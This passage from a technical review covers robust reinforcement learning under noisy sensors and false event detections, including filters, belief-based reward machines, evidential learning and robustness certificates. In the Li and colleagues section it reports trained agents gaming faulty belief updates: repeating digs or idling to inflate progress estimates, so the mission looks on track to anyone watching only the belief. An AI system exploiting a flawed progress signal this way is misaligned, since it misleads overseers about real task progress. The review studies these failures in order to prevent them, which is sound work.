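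*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) reports the same reversal in a more realistic task. A simulated drone had to reach its destination while avoiding other air traffic, and in one test it received false satellite-navigation positions of a kind absent from training. With the best existing robust method, the drone completed only 20 to 24 percent of missions, fewer than with an unhardened policy.

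Their own method starts with a policy trained against an opponent that interferes with its actions, then adds errors to the observations and increases them in stages. At each stage, it adjusts the policy's value estimates to keep the distribution of their prediction errors close to that of the previous stage. This is meant to stop the policy from losing what it has learned. The resulting policy completed 99 to 100 percent of missions under the same false positions. In a second test, where the false positions lured the drone towards obstacles, it needed up to 22 percent fewer steps than the best robust alternative.

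The staged training included false observations, but of a different type from those in the test. Its success therefore shows that robustness can carry over from one type of observation error to another, but not that robustness to sensor errors carries over to motor errors or wind. Developers can check this only by testing the policy on at least one realistic kind of noise that was left out of training.

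## Estimating the true situation before acting

Most of the policies in the previous section choose each action from the latest reading alone. Hardening makes them respond to it more cautiously, but they still discard what earlier readings revealed. A policy can instead act on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible true state and changes as observations arrive. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

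b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a belief assigns a probability to each state the machine might be in. Each update predicts where the last action has probably taken the machine, then raises the probability of states that would explain the new observation. A policy that uses only this belief can do as well as one that uses the whole history of actions and observations.

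The belief is hard to compute. The formula requires knowing the physics and the sensor's error probabilities, and a table covering every combination of position, speed, weather and wear would be far too large to store. Engineers therefore approximate the belief with a filter or a network with memory, or track a belief about only one hidden fact, such as which stage of its task the agent has reached.

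### Filters

A *Kalman filter* stores only an estimate and the variance of the estimate's error. When a reading arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), with K = M / (M + R)

M is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the sensor's error. If the physics is linear and the errors follow bell curves with known variances, the result is exactly the Bayesian belief.

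For the drifting vehicle with the noisy sensor, K settles at 0.39, the same as the best k. The two agree because, if the vehicle always cancels its whole estimated displacement, its expected position at the next step is on its mark, whatever the earlier readings were. Remembering those readings therefore gives no benefit in this example.

The filter becomes useful when conditions change. No single k suited both the perfect and the noisy sensor, but a filter given the current value of R uses K = 1 with the perfect sensor and K = 0.39 with the noisy one, matching the best fixed rule in each case. If jamming blocks ten readings in a row, the pushes make the prediction steadily less certain, so the filter raises K to 0.76 for the next reading. The fixed rule would still correct only 39 percent of the displacement shown by that reading.

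Memory also matters more for decisions that a policy makes only once. A vehicle holding its position can correct itself at every step, but one deciding whether it has stopped short of a cliff edge can't rely on later corrections. If it stands still and each reading is typically two metres off, the average of 16 independent readings is typically half a metre off.

The filter needs correct variances to work this well. Suppose jamming triples the typical sensor error from two metres to six while the filter is still set for two. The variance of the vehicle's position then rises to 10.3, instead of the 6.5 it would be with the correct setting. The filter also needs a second source, such as another sensor or a known starting point, to remove a constant sensor error. Even a good estimate doesn't protect against errors in the model of the physics. The controller in Doyle's problem was built around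 an optimal filter of this kind, and a motor 0.1 percent too strong could still destabilise it.

Filters need little computation and engineers can inspect their estimates, so they are worth using wherever there is a reasonable model of the motion and a record of the sensor's errors. For strongly nonlinear physics, a *particle filter* keeps thousands of guesses about the state, moves each one according to the model, and gives more weight to those that fit the readings. It needs the same model and error record, but more computation.

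### Networks with memory

A recurrent neural network can learn what to remember when nobody can write down the model. It carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, and training adjusts how each observation changes them. These numbers can come to act as a belief, but this isn't guaranteed, and an engineer can't easily read a probability from them.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests whether it helps to give a policy its uncertainty explicitly. In each episode, the agent receives noisy observations of a hidden label, either +1 or −1, and decides when to stop and guess. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes, with a standard deviation from 0.3 to 1.2. If each observation is the label plus an error of that size, a single observation is almost always enough when the standard deviation is 0.3. At 1.2, one observation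 in five has the wrong sign, and the agent needs about eight to guess with 99 percent accuracy. The agent therefore has to estimate the noise level as well as the label.

In a small pilot on one artificial task, a policy with an ordinary memory summary did best overall. A policy that also received a running measure of uncertainty did slightly better in the noisiest episodes and when the test was noisier than the training. It is plausible that an explicit measure of uncertainty matters most when the noise differs from the noise in training, which is the situation a military user should worry about most.

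The main drawback of recurrent policies is the difficulty of training them. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), a workshop paper on noisy event detectors, calls policies based on the whole history notoriously hard to train and wasteful of data. In the experiments on staged tasks described below, recurrent policies often learned nothing useful. They are worth trying when simulation is plentiful and no one can model the noise, but they are a poor substitute for information the developers already have.

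### A belief about the stage of a task

Developers often know the stages of a mission, but a false detection can move the agent's reward machine forward before the agent has reached the next stage. To account for this uncertainty, the agent can keep a probability for each stage instead of committing to one.

In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent in a simulated office of 12 by 9 cells has to fetch coffee from one of two machines and deliver it. Its coffee detector is right 99 percent of the time, both at a coffee machine and elsewhere. Suppose the agent visits each of the 108 cells 100 times. It makes 200 visits to cells with a machine, and the detector fires on 198. On the other 10,600 visits, the detector fires falsely 106 times. Only 198 of the 304 detections are correct, so when the detector fires, the probability that the agent has reached a coffee machine is 65 percent.

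This problem is worse for rarer events. The destination occupies only one cell, so a detection of it by an equally good detector is correct only 48 percent of the time. Similarly, a face detector with these error rates that searches for one person among 108 would be wrong in more than half of its alarms. An agent that treats each detection as fact would move to the next stage even when the detection was false.

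To update its belief, the agent combines every stage it might be in with every set of events that might have occurred, and adds up the probabilities that lead to each new stage. If b is the probability that it already has coffee, and p the probability that it is at a coffee machine now, the update is approximately

new b = b + (1 − b) × p

After the first detection, b is 65 percent. The policy receives this number as an additional input and can learn to check again rather than risk setting off with an empty cup.

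### Counting the same evidence twice

If the agent stays where it is and the detector fires again, the formula raises b to 88 percent, and a third detection raises it to 96 percent. Whether the cell contains a coffee machine doesn't change between readings, but the formula treats each reading as a new chance of finding one. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this overcounting as a limitation of their method.

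How much the belief should rise depends on why the detector makes mistakes. If it misreads a given cell the same way every time, the second detection adds no information and the belief should stay at 65 percent. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, the belief should rise to 99.5 percent. The formula's 88 percent is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

The formula's estimate also cannot go down. If the detector fires once and then stays silent in the same cell, and its errors are independent, the two readings cancel and the probability of a coffee machine returns to 2 in 108. The formula still gives 65 percent, because a reward machine that has moved forward on a false detection cannot return to its earlier state.

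This matters for the wrong-target failures in SymbolWorld. Suppose an agent reads its instruction twice, each reading is 80 percent reliable, and the readings name different symbols. The two symbols should get equal weight, but if the machine ignores further instructions once it has a target, the formula gives 80 percent to the first symbol and 16 percent to the second. This belief is better than certainty, but it still favours whichever reading came first.

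Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study policies that learn to act on such beliefs. They prove that the problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state includes the stage of the task, then compare three ways to estimate that stage. *Thresholding* accepts the most likely reading as fact. *Independent updating* uses the formula above. *Temporal dependency modelling* uses a detector that estimates the stage directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same thing are linked. On most tasks this detector is a recurrent network trained on episodes labelled with the true stage.

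In one of their tasks, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one cell its detector gives a 30 percent chance of gold. Under independent updating, a second dig there raises the belief to 51 percent, and k digs raise it to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, although every dig at that cell has the same result. The trained policies took advantage of these errors:

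| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Learned estimate of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine gold and deliver it | Digs up pyrite at one nearby cell, then leaves | Digs at the same cells again and again | Digs at several different cells |
| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen, then leave | Cleans it | Stays outside | Cleans it |

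In the driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the traffic light when it reverses. Because the light is red less than half the time, thresholding always records no violation. In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, and the robot can check only by going in. Independent updating treats every step outside as another one-in-three chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it puts the probability that all three are done at about 95 percent, so entering appears unnecessary even though the true probability is under 4 percent.

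These failures are serious because training rewards them. A faulty belief does more than add noise to an otherwise sensible policy. If there is an easy way to raise the belief without advancing the mission, training will teach the policy to use it, and the mission will seem to be going well to anyone who monitors only the belief.

Policies that used the learned stage estimate performed almost as well as policies given the true labels in all four of Li and colleagues' tasks, with eight training runs each. Recurrent policies that ignored the stages made little progress on any task. An agent can work with a less accurate estimate when it can act to get a clearer reading. In the fourth task, where a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour, all three estimates led to effective policies even though two were inaccurate on random movements. The detectors were least certain near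 the distance at which a touch counts, and the policies could avoid the ambiguity by driving closer.

The best method is also the most demanding, because it needs the true stage for thousands of training episodes. Li and colleagues used 2,000 per task, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. The method predicts the stages of one particular reward machine, so a new mission requires new labels. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the training data for accurate estimates. In military use, these could include the most important transitions.

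*RM-VLM* (2026) describes a less demanding method for labels that come from a vision-language model. Unlike independent updating, it uses the detector's true and false positive rates when it updates its belief over stages. Engineers can measure these rates without labelling the stages of every mission. However, they can't tell from error rates alone whether a second look at the same object will repeat the first mistake. To find out, they need repeated readings of the same scene, which developers should collect whenever they test a detector.

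### Learning the stages from noisy detections

Li and colleagues gave their agents a correct reward machine, whereas *Prob-IRM*, the method in Parac and colleagues' October 2026 journal paper, also learns the machine. This work directly succeeds the 2023 experiments, since Nodari and Cerutti are among its authors and the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored it.

The method alternates between learning a policy and learning the stages. During an episode, a PPO policy receives the state and the belief over stages, which independent updating supplies, and earns small extra rewards as the belief moves towards the goal. Afterwards, Prob-IRM turns the record of uncertain detections into ten definite histories. An event with a probability of 80 percent appears in about eight of them. A logic-based learning program then looks for the reward machine with the lowest score:

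score = size of the machine + penalties for the histories it fails to explain

Leaving a history unexplained carries a larger penalty when that history occurs often. The program can therefore treat a rare history as a sensor error instead of adding a stage to explain it. When the final beliefs differ too much from the actual outcomes of episodes, Prob-IRM learns a new machine and restarts the policy.

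This trade-off can also exclude real events when they are rare. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which visiting either A or B completes the task. Adding B to the machine would incur a penalty of 6, but leaving it out incurs a penalty of only 5, so the program leaves it out. As more histories accumulate, the program can switch back and forth between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The researchers consider endless switching unlikely in practice. But when they set the penalties too low in a task with two deliveries, the learned machines were too simple to complete it reliably.

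The experiments covered six tasks. Three use the office grid with random maps, and three use WaterWorld, where an agent moves among twelve drifting balls and has to touch certain colours. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except in the task with two deliveries, where both the coffee and mail detectors were noisy. The comparison methods were ISA, which learns reward machines but assumes every detection is correct, and a recurrent PPO policy with no reward machine.

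| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Succeeds at all noise levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Succeeds at all noise levels | Good without noise, even worse with it | Fails |
| Four places in order | Succeeds at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good without noise, fails with it | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learns far more slowly |
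| Red before green, blue at any time | Succeeds at all noise levels | Worse with noise | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| Four colours in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | Fails even without noise | No progress |

Parac and colleagues also ran PPO with a correct, hand-made reward machine and the same belief updates. Prob-IRM usually reached a similar final performance but often took longer because it had to discover the stages first. It fell short mainly on the four-place task at 80 percent, where one of the five sets of maps was especially difficult. ISA failed on the four-colour task because its search timed out, so that result is not evidence about the effect of noise.

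Parac and colleagues describe their percentages as sensor accuracy, but they set each detector's error rates to make the event 80 or 90 percent likely when the detector fires. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, an "80 percent" detector has to be right about 99.5 percent of the time. Their worked example uses a detector that is right 99 percent of the time. The event is only 65 percent likely when this detector fires, which makes it noisier than any detector in the main tests. In the 2023 experiments, noise altered between 1 and 50 percent of all labels, so the new results cover only the mild end of that range.

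A test of thresholds confirms this reading. With all detectors at 80 percent, a rule that accepted any event more than 70 percent likely worked well. At a threshold of 90 percent, the agent rejected every event because no detection made an event that likely, so it could not learn a reward machine. Belief updating needs no threshold. A threshold is simpler and can work as well, but only if the developers know how reliable detections are and that reliability holds in the field.

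With 80 percent detectors, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but their performance began to slip at four and fell drastically at five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free histories become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each event survives in a sampled history with probability 0.8, about half of the three-event histories are complete, but only a third of the five-event ones. The search for a machine also takes up more of the training time on longer tasks. It took less than 0.01 percent for the coffee task, but for the four-place task with 80 percent detectors it took 27 percent on average and 75 percent in the worst case.

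This limit applies to learning the stages, not to tracking them. The drone's reward machine in the 2023 scenario has five states, but the planners wrote it from their intelligence. If the stages of a mission are known, writing them down is safer than learning them, and maintaining a belief over them takes little computation. A learned reward machine can also omit a required step. If the agent can never reach the office without passing the coffee machine, the learned reward machine may leave out the coffee, because reaching the office is enough to explain every success. A learned mission plan might likewise omit an identity check that happened to precede every success in training.

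When Parac and colleagues made every detector in the coffee task noisy, Prob-IRM, which learns its machine, did better than the correct hand-made machine. Small probabilities of false detections added up over an episode until the belief indicated that the task was finished, which ended the episode early. The learned machine happened to accumulate them more slowly. Parac and colleagues report that overcounting had little practical effect in their experiments, but the simulated sensors seem to make a new random error at each step, so the tests would not show what happens when a detector keeps repeating the same mistake.

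The most realistic test of Prob-IRM replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers both missed events and raised false alarms, and some were much better than others. Their average F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.95 for mail down to 0.59 for an obstacle that ends the episode in failure. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the hand-made machine, but neither performed well. When detectors are this poor, better stage-tracking does not remove the need for a better detector.

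### Evidential learning

Prob-IRM assumes that the developers know how often each detector errs. In practice they have to estimate this from tests, and an estimate from ten tests is less reliable than one from a hundred. An ordinary probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Nodari and Cerutti suggested *evidential learning and reasoning* as a possible remedy, because it tracks the amount of evidence behind each probability.

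One framework for this is subjective logic, which *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses to represent advice from people who may be unsure. An opinion divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. To convert it into a probability, one adds to the belief a share of the uncertainty, normally half if nothing else is known. In the standard rule for counted evidence, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give

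belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a detector was correct in nine out of ten tests. The belief in a detection is then 75 percent, the disbelief 8 percent and the uncertainty 17 percent. If it was correct in 90 out of 100, the uncertainty is only 2 percent. The corresponding probabilities, 83 and 89 percent, are close, but the first could be further off. With no other information, the detector's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 98 percent after ten tests, but only from 82 to 94 percent after a hundred. A policy that also receives the uncertainty could take a second look in the first case and proceed in the second.

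Counting works for a detector with a test record. A neural network that receives an unfamiliar image has no record for that image, so *evidential deep learning* trains the network to output an amount of evidence along with its prediction. Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version for numerical predictions. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, and the other three separate two kinds of uncertainty:

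variance from noise = β / (α − 1), variance from lack of knowledge = β / (ν(α − 1))

ν acts like a number of observations. If α = 3 and β = 4, the noise variance is 2. The variance from lack of knowledge is also 2 when ν = 1, but only 0.1 when ν = 20. More training data should reduce the lack of knowledge but not the noise. The method is attractive for small onboard computers because one pass through one network gives both variances, while the common alternative is to run several networks and compare their answers.

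Researchers have used evidential learning in reinforcement learning, but mostly for other purposes. Rajakrishnan and colleagues use it to choose which past experiences an agent trains on again. In five small arcade-style games, with ten trials each, their agent scored 258 on Space Invaders against 222 for an earlier evidential agent, but did worse than an older method on Freeway and on a simple hill-climbing task. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies evidential learning to estimates of future reward to guide exploration when the physics changes. *SEVI* (2026) comes closest to an assurance role. Its network estimates the probability of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a recovery policy can step in during real-world training. None of these papers tests whether evidential learning protects a finished policy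 from noisy sensors or false event labels.

Critics doubt that the networks' uncertainty estimates are reliable. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge does not disappear with infinite data, though by definition it should. They conclude that when these methods do well on practical tasks, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) find in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. Comparing them may reveal that one image is less familiar than another, but an uncertainty of 17 percent need not correspond to ten tests' worth of evidence.

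*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) reports that evidential networks cannot learn from examples to which they assign no evidence, and that they lose considerable accuracy on large, complex datasets. It proposes a correction to the training objective. Ensembles of networks, a rival method, can evidently fail to become less uncertain as they see more data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tests for this failure and presents a modified ensemble to correct it.

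These objections apply to networks that learn to output evidence. They don't apply to the counting rule, whose formula reduces uncertainty to 2 percent after a hundred tests. Developers can therefore use the counting rule now to assign uncertainty to a tested detector, provided the tests resemble the mission. They should use a network's uncertainty only to rank inputs until they have compared it with actual errors, including errors on unfamiliar data.

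### How far the 2023 call has been met

Research on reward machines has advanced since Nodari and Cerutti called for hardening. Their agents treated every detection as fact, but developers can now give a policy a belief over the stages, and the experiments show that the policy can learn to use it. Li and colleagues have also identified the conditions under which such beliefs become badly wrong.

The evidential part of the proposal remains largely untested. Prob-IRM uses ordinary probabilities and fixed error rates, so it would treat a detector tested ten times the same as one tested a hundred times. Its noise is random, mostly affects one detector, and is mild compared with the noise in the 2023 experiments. Neither Parac and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested against an opponent who deliberately triggers false detections. Independent updating looks especially vulnerable to such an opponent,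 because repeated false signals raise the belief and later silence does not lower it.

The tasks are also still toy problems involving grids, drifting balls and a simulated robot car. Parac and colleagues did not repeat the CookieWorld and SymbolWorld tests, so there is no direct measurement of how much of the lost performance a belief recovers. They report average returns, which do not distinguish an agent that runs out of time from one that completes the wrong task. It would be useful to rerun the 2023 tests with a belief-based policy and a real image detector whose mistakes persist, and to count wrong-target failures separately.

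## Proving how much noise a policy can take

A test may miss the most damaging error, however many errors it includes. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that performance or behaviour stays within a bound for every error inside the noise budget. The true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the worst test result, but no worse than the certified bound. If the two numbers are far apart, either the test missed a damaging error or the bound is too pessimistic, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

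### A bound for the vehicle

Take the drifting vehicle with the noisy sensor again, but suppose engineers know only that each sensor error is at most 2 metres and each push at most 1 metre. If the vehicle is now within X metres of its mark and k is between 0 and 1, then after the next step it is at most

(1 − k)X + 2k + 1

metres away. This is no more than X as long as X is at least 2 + 1/k. A vehicle that starts within 2 + 1/k metres of its mark therefore never leaves that zone, whatever the errors do. The zone extends 3 metres for k = 1 and about 4.6 metres for k = 0.39. A tighter bound is impossible, because a constant sensor error of 2 metres and a steady push of 1 metre can together take the vehicle to the edge of the zone.

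The rule that does better on average is therefore worse in the worst case, and both can be true under the same noise. Suppose every sensor error is exactly 2 metres and every push exactly 1 metre, with random directions. The variances are 4 and 1, as before, so the typical distance is still 2.24 metres for k = 1 and 1.60 for k = 0.39. With k = 1, the vehicle is 3 metres off half the time and 1 metre off the other half. With k = 0.39, it is usually closer, but it is more than 3 metres off in about 6 percent of steps and more than 4.4 metres off in about one step in 10,000, which a test of 1,000 steps would probably miss.

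The better rule depends on the requirement. If there is a ditch 4 metres from the mark, only k = 1 is safe of the two. If the vehicle relays radio signals that weaken gradually with distance, k = 0.39 gives better service. If the mission requires both a typical distance below 2 metres and a hard limit of 4, k = 0.7 meets both requirements, with a typical distance of 1.8 metres and a bound of 3.4, while neither of the other rules does. An approver who writes down only one of these requirements may get a rule that fails the other.

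In this bound, each metre added to the sensor's limit adds a metre to the zone, so doubling the limit from 2 metres to 4 adds 2 metres. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) derives a similar relationship for a wider class of problems. If every reading is within r of the true state and the policy treats it as exact, the bound on lost performance grows in proportion to r.

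### Bounds on a network's output

The vehicle's rule has one number, while a neural network has thousands, but engineers can still bound its output for every input within ε of a reading. The simplest way is to pass the whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. A very small network shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the reading is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the true x is between 0.5 and 1.5. Then h₁ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and h₂ is between 0 and 0.5. Combining these ranges as if they were independent gives an output between 0 and 1.5. The actual output is always between 0.5 and 1, because both neurons receive the same x, so one can't be at its minimum while the other is at its maximum. The computed bound is therefore correct, but three times as wide as the actual range.

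*Convex relaxation* reduces this slack. It encloses each neuron's bent response between straight lines and tracks how those lines depend on x. With well-chosen lines, the bound for this network is exactly 0.5 to 1, although bounds for large networks usually keep some slack. When a policy chooses among a few actions, such bounds can guide the choice. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, that bounds the estimated value of each action over all states within ε and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

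These bounds cover a single decision and become much weaker when extended to a whole run. Andam and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah policy, a network with two layers of 64 neurons, using an adjusted λ. It lost only 4 percent of its return against the strongest opponent at ε = 0.15, which is a good test result, but their bound does not guarantee it. To guarantee a discounted loss that small with γ = 0.99, the worst errors could shift no more than 0.02 percent of the action probability on average, even for a policy that earned the largest reward at every step. Their training also drops one term of the bound and estimates the largest reward from recent runs.

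Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, bound the loss using the network's weights:

loss of value ≤ α × c × L × ε

L is an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input, which Pedley and colleagues calculate by multiplying a limit for each layer. The factor α depends on the rewards and the discount factor, and c depends on how randomly the policy acts. For their Hopper policy, with two layers of 256 neurons, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.075, the bound is about 5,900 × L times the largest reward. This exceeds the most any policy could lose unless L is below about 0.034. Even the vehicle's cautious rule has a sensitivity of 0.39, more than ten times that threshold. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They also use the older constant in α that Andam and colleagues call incorrect. Correcting it raises the bound by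 only 1 percent here, but the uncorrected bound is not proven.

Their main theorem concerns pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero, for example to fit it onto a small onboard computer. Pruning cannot increase any layer's limit, so it cannot increase L. The paper's title overstates this theorem, because reducing the upper limit on the damage does not necessarily reduce the damage itself. In the small network above, removing h₂ from the output lowers L from 2 to 1.4. But h₂ was cancelling part of h₁, so without it the output ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, which is twice as wide as before.

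The measured results, averaged over five training runs, are also mixed. On HalfCheetah, removing the smallest 90 percent of the weights raised the score under the most damaging disturbance by 24 percent and left the clean score almost unchanged. On Walker2d, a different pruning method lowered the corresponding score by 19 percent and the clean score by 10 percent, even at its best pruning level. The theorem applies only to fixed weights, and further training can enlarge them again. Developers who prune a policy should therefore repeat its robustness tests.

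### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee without any analysis of the network's weights. It was developed for classifiers, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the idea. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and chooses the class that the network assigns most often. If one class is sufficiently more likely than the others, the choice provably stays the same for any error up to a certain size, the *certified radius*. For a class with probability p, this radius is at least

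σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.13 for p = 0.9 and 0.23 for p = 0.99.

This works because a false reading only moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. If the reading moves by ε, the share of the probability that can change is at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

which is 38 percent for ε = σ and 95 percent for ε = 4σ. The same reasoning applies to whole runs of a policy that adds noise to its own readings. If such a policy succeeds in 95 percent of runs without other errors, it still succeeds in at least 57 percent when ε = σ. A tighter version of the argument raises this to 74 percent.

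Here ε is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all steps of the run, so persistent errors use it up quickly. A sensor that is off by 0.01 at each of 400 steps uses a budget of 0.2.

Li and colleagues extend these guarantees from the average return to a measure that penalises bad runs:

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × return)), with β below zero

Suppose one policy always scores 10, and another scores 12 in nine runs out of ten and −8 in the tenth. Both average 10, but with β = −0.5 the second has a value of only −3.4. To find a lower bound on this measure, Li and colleagues consider every probability distribution over runs that differs from the undisturbed one by no more than the errors could cause. This set also includes distributions that no real error could produce, which can make the bound too low but never too high. They find the worst distribution in the set by searching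 for two numbers, using a small sample of simulated runs. They then compute the bound from a larger sample and subtract a margin for sampling error, so that it holds with 99 percent confidence.

They tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad, with σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1. They also tested it on balancing a pole on a cart and deciding when to repair a machine. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified bound, but too much lowered it. On Lunar Lander, the bound rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The repair problem suggests why. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the wear reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overly cautious policy spends money on needless repairs.

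The bounds are not very informative for large budgets, however. On Lunar Lander, a budget of 0.2 is four times σ, so the errors could change up to 95 percent of the probability. At a budget of 1, the bound is close to the lowest possible return. This may partly explain why risk-averse training, which makes very low returns rarer, helped most at large budgets. The derivation also assumes that only the first reading is wrong. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because Kumar, Levine and Feizi had shown that, for this kind of smoothing, an opponent gains nothing by spreading a fixed budget over the run.

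Increasing σ extends the guarantee but makes the policy perform worse, because it acts on noisier readings. If engineers smoothed the vehicle's readings with σ = 2, its typical distance from the mark would rise from 2.24 to 3 metres for k = 1 and from 1.60 to 1.88 metres for k = 0.39. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes this trade-off as an obstacle to practical use and presents a training method meant to raise certified returns. It covers only policies that choose among a fixed set of actions.

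### The largest tolerable observation error

A designer often does not know how wrong a sensor will be. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, therefore start from the loss that the mission can tolerate and compute the largest sensor error that keeps the loss within it. Their errors are changes in probabilities. If a detector recognises an object 90 percent of the time, δ = 0.05 means that the true figure could be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent. They look for

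the largest δ such that V(assumed sensor) − V(any sensor within δ) ≤ Δ

where V is the expected return and Δ the tolerated loss. A larger δ can never make the worst case better, so they can find the answer by repeatedly halving an interval. They try δ = 0.5, move up if the loss is tolerable and down if it is not, and after 24 halvings know δ to within a ten-millionth.

The proof requires computing the worst case for each δ, the limit on how far the observation probabilities can shift. The policy must be a finite-state controller, which is a small set of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next observation determines the next node. At every node, the calculation shifts as much probability as δ allows towards the observations with the worst consequences.

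| Task | Tolerated loss | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger: listen, then choose the door without the tiger | 5% | 0.003 |
| Tiger | 25% | 0.015 |
| RockSample: find valuable rocks on a 5 × 5 grid | 5% | 0.14 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 25% | 0.71 |
| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid, 16,385 states | 10% | 0.42 |
| Rover choosing between a sandy short cut and a longer path | 20% | 0.20 |

The amount of noise a policy can tolerate varies widely between tasks. In the standard version of Tiger, the agent hears correctly 85 percent of the time, and a drop to 83.5 percent can reduce the policy's value by a quarter. On the small RockSample grid, even the most misleading sensor that the method allows reduces the value by only 35 percent. A single accuracy requirement for all sensors would therefore be far too strict for some missions and too lax for others.

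These guarantees have almost no slack. For Tiger and the small RockSample grid, Kraske and colleagues also tried 100,000 randomly altered sensor models within δ, and the worst caused the full tolerated loss. The calculation took about half an hour for the 8 × 8 grid. It lets the sensor's error rates depend on everything that has happened so far, as they might when an opponent adapts. Assuming fixed error rates allows a slightly larger δ in some tasks, but on a 7 × 7 grid it lengthened the calculation from six minutes to three and a half hours.

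Another of their examples compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is right 99 percent of the time and the other for a machine that is right about 90 percent. Both initially passed about one faulty part in 100, but the policy designed for the poorer machine tolerated much more inaccuracy. A better sensor can therefore make a system more fragile if the policy relies on it more heavily.

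The method needs a complete model with a finite number of states, so it does not apply directly to a deep network that reads continuous sensor data. It could suit a small task with a reward machine, whose stages resemble memory nodes. The method assumes that an observation with zero probability in the original model stays impossible, so analysts would have to start with an event detector that already makes some mistakes. If they started with a perfect detector, as the 2023 reconnaissance experiments did in training, the calculation would exclude every false label and the policy would appear completely safe.

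### What certificates leave out

A certificate does not apply to errors larger than its budget, and an opponent has good reason to cause them. Under the rule with k = 1, a single 10-metre sensor error sends the vehicle about 10 metres off target, far outside the certified zone of 3 metres.

The proof also depends on an accurate model of the machine. The replacement gearbox from the earlier example makes the vehicle travel 2.3 times as far as commanded. With that gearbox, the rule with k = 1, which an approver might have chosen for its better guarantee, becomes unstable and its certificate no longer holds. The bound for k = 0.39 falls from 4.6 to 3.1 metres, because the gearbox enlarges that rule's small corrections.

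A numerical limit such as 0.1 is not useful for many false reports, because a message such as "the bridge is clear" is either true or false. Limits on probabilities, like those of Kraske and colleagues, work better for unreliable detectors. But an opponent with a convincing decoy can make a false detection almost certain, and a limit high enough to cover that may leave no useful guarantee.

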